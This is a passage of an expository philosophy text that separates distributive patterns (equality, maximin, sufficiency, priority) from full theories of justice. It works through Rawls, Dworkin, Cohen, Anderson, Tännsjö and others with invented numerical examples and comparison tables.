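Equality of standing needs an account of which relationships should be equal, though it does not need a unit. Samuel Scheffler suggests that in an equal relationship, each person's equally important interests play an equal part in joint decisions. This requirement is plausible for a marriage, where it would be unjust if the husband's interests always prevailed. Scheffler extends a version of it to citizens, but Bengtson and Nielsen doubt that strangers who share a state must give one another's interests that much weight, and think it is enough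 for them to relate as sufficients. The distinction between relating as equals and relating as sufficients also helps explain how the relationship between teachers and students can be unequal without being unjust.

Their proposal does more than apply the old pattern to a new good. Having enough standing includes being treated as a moral equal, so the threshold itself involves a comparison between people. Someone whom others regard as a lesser being falls below it, however well they treat her in other ways. In elections, where the spheric version may require full equality, having enough standing would mean having equal standing.

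## Full theories of justice that share a pattern's name

Bengtson and Nielsen call their view relational sufficiency, although its threshold includes a requirement of equality. Names in this field are often similarly misleading, because philosophers use the same word for a pattern and for a complete theory that also specifies the currency, scope, site and justification. Someone who attacks "egalitarianism" or defends "maximin" may mean either a rule for ranking lists of numbers or a whole account of justice.

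### What the four names can mean

In the broadest sense, an egalitarian believes that all human beings have equal moral worth. For centuries, egalitarians mainly had to argue for this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egalitarianism gives the example of Mary Wollstonecraft, who argued in 1792 that women seemed weak because of their upbringing. Another example is Anténor Firmin, a Haitian scholar who showed in 1885 that the anthropologists who ranked races by measuring skulls had assumed their conclusion.

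In a narrower sense, an egalitarian is someone who accepts equality as a distributive pattern. People can oppose many actual inequalities without being egalitarians in this sense. Karl Marx, for example, attacked the exploitation of workers but regarded equality as a bourgeois ideal. He thought goods should go to each according to need, which can require unequal shares.

"Egalitarian" also describes the theories of Rawls, Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen, Elizabeth Anderson and others, which differ in both pattern and currency. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual interests into a collective choice, the "egalitarian rule" is maximin. It ranks (6, 1,000) above (5, 5), whereas equality as a pattern ranks (5, 5) higher.

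"Maximin" can mean the distributive rule, the decision rule or Rawls's entire theory. Harsanyi presented his critique of Rawls's theory as a critique of "the maximin principle", although the theory contains much else. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) recommends keeping the name for the decision rule, because he thought using it for the difference principle would wrongly suggest that his main argument assumes an extreme dislike of risk. He did not always follow this advice. He wrote of "the maximin equity criterion" in 1974, and Shenoy and Martin cite another use from 1978.

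A "sufficientarian" may accept only the positive thesis, that reaching the threshold is especially important. Axelsen and Nielsen note in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* that many people who are not sufficientarians accept this too. A sufficientarian may also accept the negative thesis and treat sufficiency as a complete account of distributive justice. That account gives no grounds for objecting to (10, 500) if 10 is enough.

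"Prioritarian" can refer to a weighting, on which benefits to the worse off count for more when we judge which distribution is better. It can also refer to a consequentialist moral theory, which adds that the right act is always the one with the best weighted outcome. Suppose a thief could take 5 units from someone at 20 and give them to someone at 5, with no other effects. The weighting implies that the resulting distribution would be better, but only the consequentialist theory implies that the thief should go ahead. Someone who accepts the weighting may also believe that property rights forbid the theft.

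### Rawls's theory in full

Rawls describes a fair situation for choosing principles of justice and then argues that people in that situation would choose certain ones. Rawls points out that a reader can accept either part without the other. The fair situation is the original position, in which people do not know even their own ideas of a good life. They want to advance their own aims and take no interest in one another's. Rawls argues that they would reject the principle of utility, because none of them has a reason to accept a lasting loss for the sake of a larger total. They would instead choose the following, in order of priority:

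1. Everyone has the same basic liberties, including the vote, freedom of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest.
2. Positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with the same talent and motivation have the same prospects whatever their social background.
3. Social and economic inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This is the difference principle.

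Maximin appears only in the principle with the lowest priority. The next table compares the laws of three invented societies and the incomes that a worse-off and a better-off group can expect in each.

| Society | Basic liberties | Opportunities | Expected incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal | Fair | (20, 30) |
| B | Equal | Some positions closed to one group | (25, 35) |
| C | Some citizens cannot vote | Fair | (30, 40) |

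Maximin applied to income selects C, while Rawls's theory selects A. Rawls holds that higher incomes cannot justify denying some citizens the vote, and that people who could not compete for the closed positions would be right to complain even if the closure made them richer. He also describes a more general conception of justice, on which every social good must be equal unless an inequality benefits everyone. That conception would let people give up political rights for income, and he sets it aside in favour of the ranked principles.

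Rawls's theory compares people's shares of social primary goods, which a rational person wants whatever else she wants. These are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. Rawls calls health and intelligence natural primary goods because the basic structure of society influences them but has less direct control over them.

As Rawls's reply to Nozick implies, the difference principle compares lifetime prospects under different institutions, not the holdings of particular people. Once those institutions are in place, Rawls relies on pure procedural justice, in which the only test of a result is whether it came from a fair procedure. He compares this to gambling, where if people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever each ends up with is fair, but only if they actually made the bets. Likewise, if Ann has 20 and Bob has 35 after both have followed the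 rules of a just society, Rawls has no reason to call (25, 30) more just. Nozick's classification of maximin as an end-state principle therefore fits the rule alone better than it fits Rawls's theory.

Even the pattern in Rawls's theory is open to dispute. Suppose the worst-off and better-off groups can expect (5, 8) under one structure and (5, 10) under another. Maximin ranks the two equally. But Rawls also states a "lexical difference principle", which is leximin, and it selects (5, 10). He thought he would not need it in practice, because when the better off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to help the worst off as well.

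According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference principle can be read as forbidding either every inequality that fails to benefit the worst off or only those that harm them. *On the Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle* (Boyer 2024) takes a demanding view and breaks ties by minimising inequality, which selects (5, 8). Boyer argues that it cannot be fair for only the best off to gain from productive cooperation. But the same tie-breaker ranks (5, 5) above (5, 8), so it recommends levelling down, which Rawls wanted to avoid. Leximin is the better reading of Rawls's text, though it fits less well with his talk of mutual benefit.

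The original position supports the difference principle less directly than the shared name "maximin" suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that the maximin decision rule alone cannot justify the principle. The rule makes sense when the alternatives might be intolerable, but a society that guarantees equal liberties and an adequate minimum, and otherwise maximises average utility, does not pose that risk. More generally, Axelsen and Shields observe that contract arguments can lead to almost any combination of pattern and scope, depending on how the theorist describes the contract.

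### Dworkin, Cohen and luck egalitarianism

Dworkin's currency is resources, including personal ones such as health and talent. He imagines shipwreck survivors who bid clamshells for an island's resources until nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own. This "envy test" takes work and leisure into account. Suppose one person earns £1,200 a week for 60 hours' work, another earns £600 for 30 hours, and neither would swap. Dworkin counts their shares as equal, though an egalitarian about income would not. Illness or a lack of marketable talent can upset the equality later, so he adds compensation, set at the level of insurance people would have bought in advance. People bear the losses from gambles they chose to take.

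Cohen's currency is access to advantage, which covers opportunities for welfare as well as resources. But he disagrees most sharply with Rawls about the site of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egalitarianism describes a talented person who will become a surgeon only if she is paid three times a certain lower wage. Suppose the worst-off person and the potential surgeon would have (10, 10) if she did other work, (12, 30) if she practised at triple pay and (14, 14) if she practised at the lower wage.

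If justice governs only institutions, lawmakers have to take her refusal to work for the lower wage as given, and the difference principle selects (12, 30). Cohen thinks justice also governs her wage demands. On his view, the inequality is necessary only because she insists on it, and she would work for the lower wage if she accepted the difference principle in her own life. The same maximin rule then selects (14, 14), because applying justice to her choices adds that distribution to the available options.

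Tan (2008), in *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*, separates luck egalitarians such as Dworkin and Cohen from "democratic" egalitarians such as Anderson and Rawls by asking why they want to limit inequality. Luck egalitarians object to disadvantage due to bad luck, whereas democratic egalitarians think the gap between rich and poor should be no larger than citizens who regard one another as equals could reasonably accept. Some readers count Rawls as a luck egalitarian because he says that differences in class and talent are morally arbitrary. Tan disagrees, arguing that Rawls uses this idea to work out what equality requires and not to explain why equality matters.

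Tan's own version of luck egalitarianism applies only to goods beyond those people need for subsistence, and only to the way institutions treat luck. Eye colour, for example, is a matter of luck, but it raises a question of justice only if institutions give people different opportunities because of it. A separate duty to meet basic needs can take precedence, which answers the objection that luck egalitarians would abandon people who are destitute through their own bad choices. That duty gives less protection to someone who can feed herself but cannot afford to take part in ordinary social life. So someone who calls herself a luck egalitarian may put a form of sufficiency first and apply equality only to what remains.

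### Anderson's threshold

Anderson's theory, which she calls democratic equality, aims for a society in which nobody dominates, exploits or excludes anyone else. She holds that citizens owe one another lifelong access to the capabilities they need to function as human beings, as workers in a shared economy and as citizens of a democracy. She describes this as equality in the space of capabilities. Everyone must have the same number of votes, but for most capabilities she requires only enough to stand as an equal. For example, everyone must be able to learn to read and have access to decent food, but it is no injustice if only a few people have doctorates, and nobody has a claim to eat like a gourmet.

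Suppose an educational level of 10 is enough to take part in public life as an equal. Two people at (10, 40) meet Anderson's requirement and two at (8, 8) do not, but equality as a pattern favours (8, 8). *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* accordingly lists Anderson's theory among "revised sufficiency views", and criticises such views for denying that inequality matters once everyone has enough. That criticism is only partly fair to Anderson, who objects to concentrations of property that leave some people at the mercy of others and argues for narrower gaps in pay. However, she objects to these inequalities because of how they affect relations between people. Her theory is egalitarian in its aim and justification, and mostly sufficientarian in its pattern.

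Martha Nussbaum also combines capabilities with thresholds. Her theory, based on human dignity, lists capabilities that every society must secure. Adler, by contrast, gives priority to people with low lifetime well-being and justifies this priority by comparing individuals' claims. The table briefly compares these theories, and specialists would dispute some of its entries.

| Theory | Currency | Scope | Site | Pattern | Justification |
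|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Social primary goods | Members of one society | Basic structure | Equal liberties, then fair opportunity, then maximin | Choice in the original position |
| Dworkin | Resources, including health and talent | Members of one society | Government and economic institutions | Equality, judged by the envy test | People should bear the costs of their choices but not of bad luck |
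| Cohen | Access to advantage | No built-in limit to one society | Institutions and personal choices | Equality, except for differences due to choice | Disadvantage through bad luck is unfair |
| Anderson | Capabilities for standing as an equal | Mainly fellow citizens | Institutions and social norms | Mostly sufficiency, with equality for votes | What equals owe one another |
| Nussbaum | A list of central capabilities | People in every society | Mainly governments | Sufficiency for each capability | Human dignity |
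| Adler | Lifetime well-being | A fixed population | Mainly public policy | Priority | Fairness between individual claims |

Of the four theories that philosophers usually call egalitarian, only Dworkin's and Cohen's make equality the main pattern for economic goods.

### Mistakes that the names encourage

People often mistakenly reject a pattern because a theory that contains it has failed. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin criticised Rawls for imagining the people in the original position as heads of families, which hides inequalities between husbands and wives. This is a serious objection to how he set up the choice of principles, but not to maximin. Okin argued that Rawls's principles would challenge gender injustice if people applied them consistently, including within the family. Similarly, a Rawlsian could answer Arrow's objection about the haemophiliac by changing the currency to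 capabilities and keeping maximin.

People also make the reverse mistake of crediting a theory with the merits of its pattern. Maximin never ranks a distribution lower when everyone has more, but Rawls's theory can if we measure what people have by income. Suppose two groups are both richer in society B than in society A, but B closes some positions to one of them. Rawls's theory selects A. That may well be the right choice, but a Rawlsian cannot cite maximin to show that the theory never makes everyone poorer.

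Maximin also has the merit of requiring only comparisons of levels, which Rawls counts in favour of the difference principle. His theory, however, must first combine several goods into an index, and maximin does not determine how to weight them. Suppose labourers have 10 units of income and 3 of authority at work, while clerks have 8 and 6. If a unit of authority counts as much as a unit of income, the labourers are worse off, with 13 to the clerks' 14. If it counts half as much, the clerks are worse off, with 11 to the labourers' 11.5.

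Another mistake is to assume that a pattern comes with a particular currency. Critics of Rawls ask why a surfer in Malibu who chooses to live on very little should count as one of the worst off, alongside someone with a lifelong disability. Maximin gives the surfer an early claim to help if the currency is income, but if it is happiness, he may be one of the best off and have no such claim. The objection therefore applies to maximin only when it is combined with a currency such as income.

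### Tännsjö's "maximin/leximin theory"

In *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö compares the three theories of distributive justice he considers most plausible: utilitarianism, with or without extra weight for the worse off; egalitarianism; and what he calls the maximin/leximin theory. He argues that all three imply, for example, that health services should spend less on slightly prolonging the lives of dying patients and more on treating mental illness. If the theories do agree on this, a health service could act on it without first deciding which theory is true.

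Tännsjö, however, presents all the theories as ways of judging policies by their effects on people's happiness. The maximin/leximin theory is leximin applied to happiness, so it ranks (2, 6, 6) above (2, 5, 55). Tännsjö takes from Rawls the rationale that people lead separate lives, so a gain to one person cannot compensate another for a loss. He acknowledges that Rawls would not apply his principles to individual patients, but thinks anyone who takes this rationale seriously should.

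A Rawlsian critic replies that Tännsjö leaves out a genuinely Rawlsian view. The critic argues that the separateness of persons does not by itself lead to the difference principle, which offers fair terms to people who produce goods together and have an equal initial claim to what they produce. A Rawlsian approach to health care would therefore ask whether the procedures for setting priorities are fair and whether each person could accept them, without assuming from the start that happiness is what should be distributed. The critic adds that many patients want treatment that would slightly extend their lives, and that Tännsjö cannot simply dismiss this preference as irrational, because those patients may not accept any of his theories.

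The critic is right that the maximin/leximin theory is not Rawls's. Rawls restricts his principles to institutions. He also says that when people have no prior claims to a stock of goods and did not produce it together, it is natural to divide it by need or to maximise satisfaction. So Tännsjö cannot count Rawls's theory among those that support his conclusions.

The agreement between theories should impress people who already judge policies by their effects on happiness, but this objection means it gives others much less reason to accept Tännsjö's conclusions. The objection does not show that the conclusions are wrong, or that maximin is a bad rule for happiness, which Tännsjö could defend without mentioning Rawls. The critic's alternative also gives a health service little guidance, since two fair procedures might produce opposite priorities, and the critic leaves open whether health care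 belongs to the basic structure.

### Filling in the blanks

Before judging a claim about one of these views, a reader can check whether the claim specifies everything the pattern leaves open. One such claim is that maximin requires hospitals to treat the sickest patients first.

- **Currency:** Does "worst off" mean having the poorest health, the least happiness or the lowest income?
- **Scope:** Do only the hospital's patients count, or everyone the health service covers?
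- **Site:** Does the rule govern doctors' decisions, the policies of the health service or only the basic structure?
- **Period:** Should we look at how patients are now or at their whole lives?
- **Weight:** Do any other principles take precedence?
- **Justification:** Does the reason for accepting the rule apply to medical treatment?

If the currency is present health and the rule governs doctors' decisions, the claim is true whenever treatment would help the sickest patient. It is often false in Tännsjö's version. Suppose a patient with severe pneumonia has had a very happy life and would have a lifetime level of 80 even if she died now, while a physically healthier patient with depression is at 30. The patient with depression comes first. Rawls's difference principle does not apply to a doctor's choice between patients, so the claim counts neither for nor against his theory.
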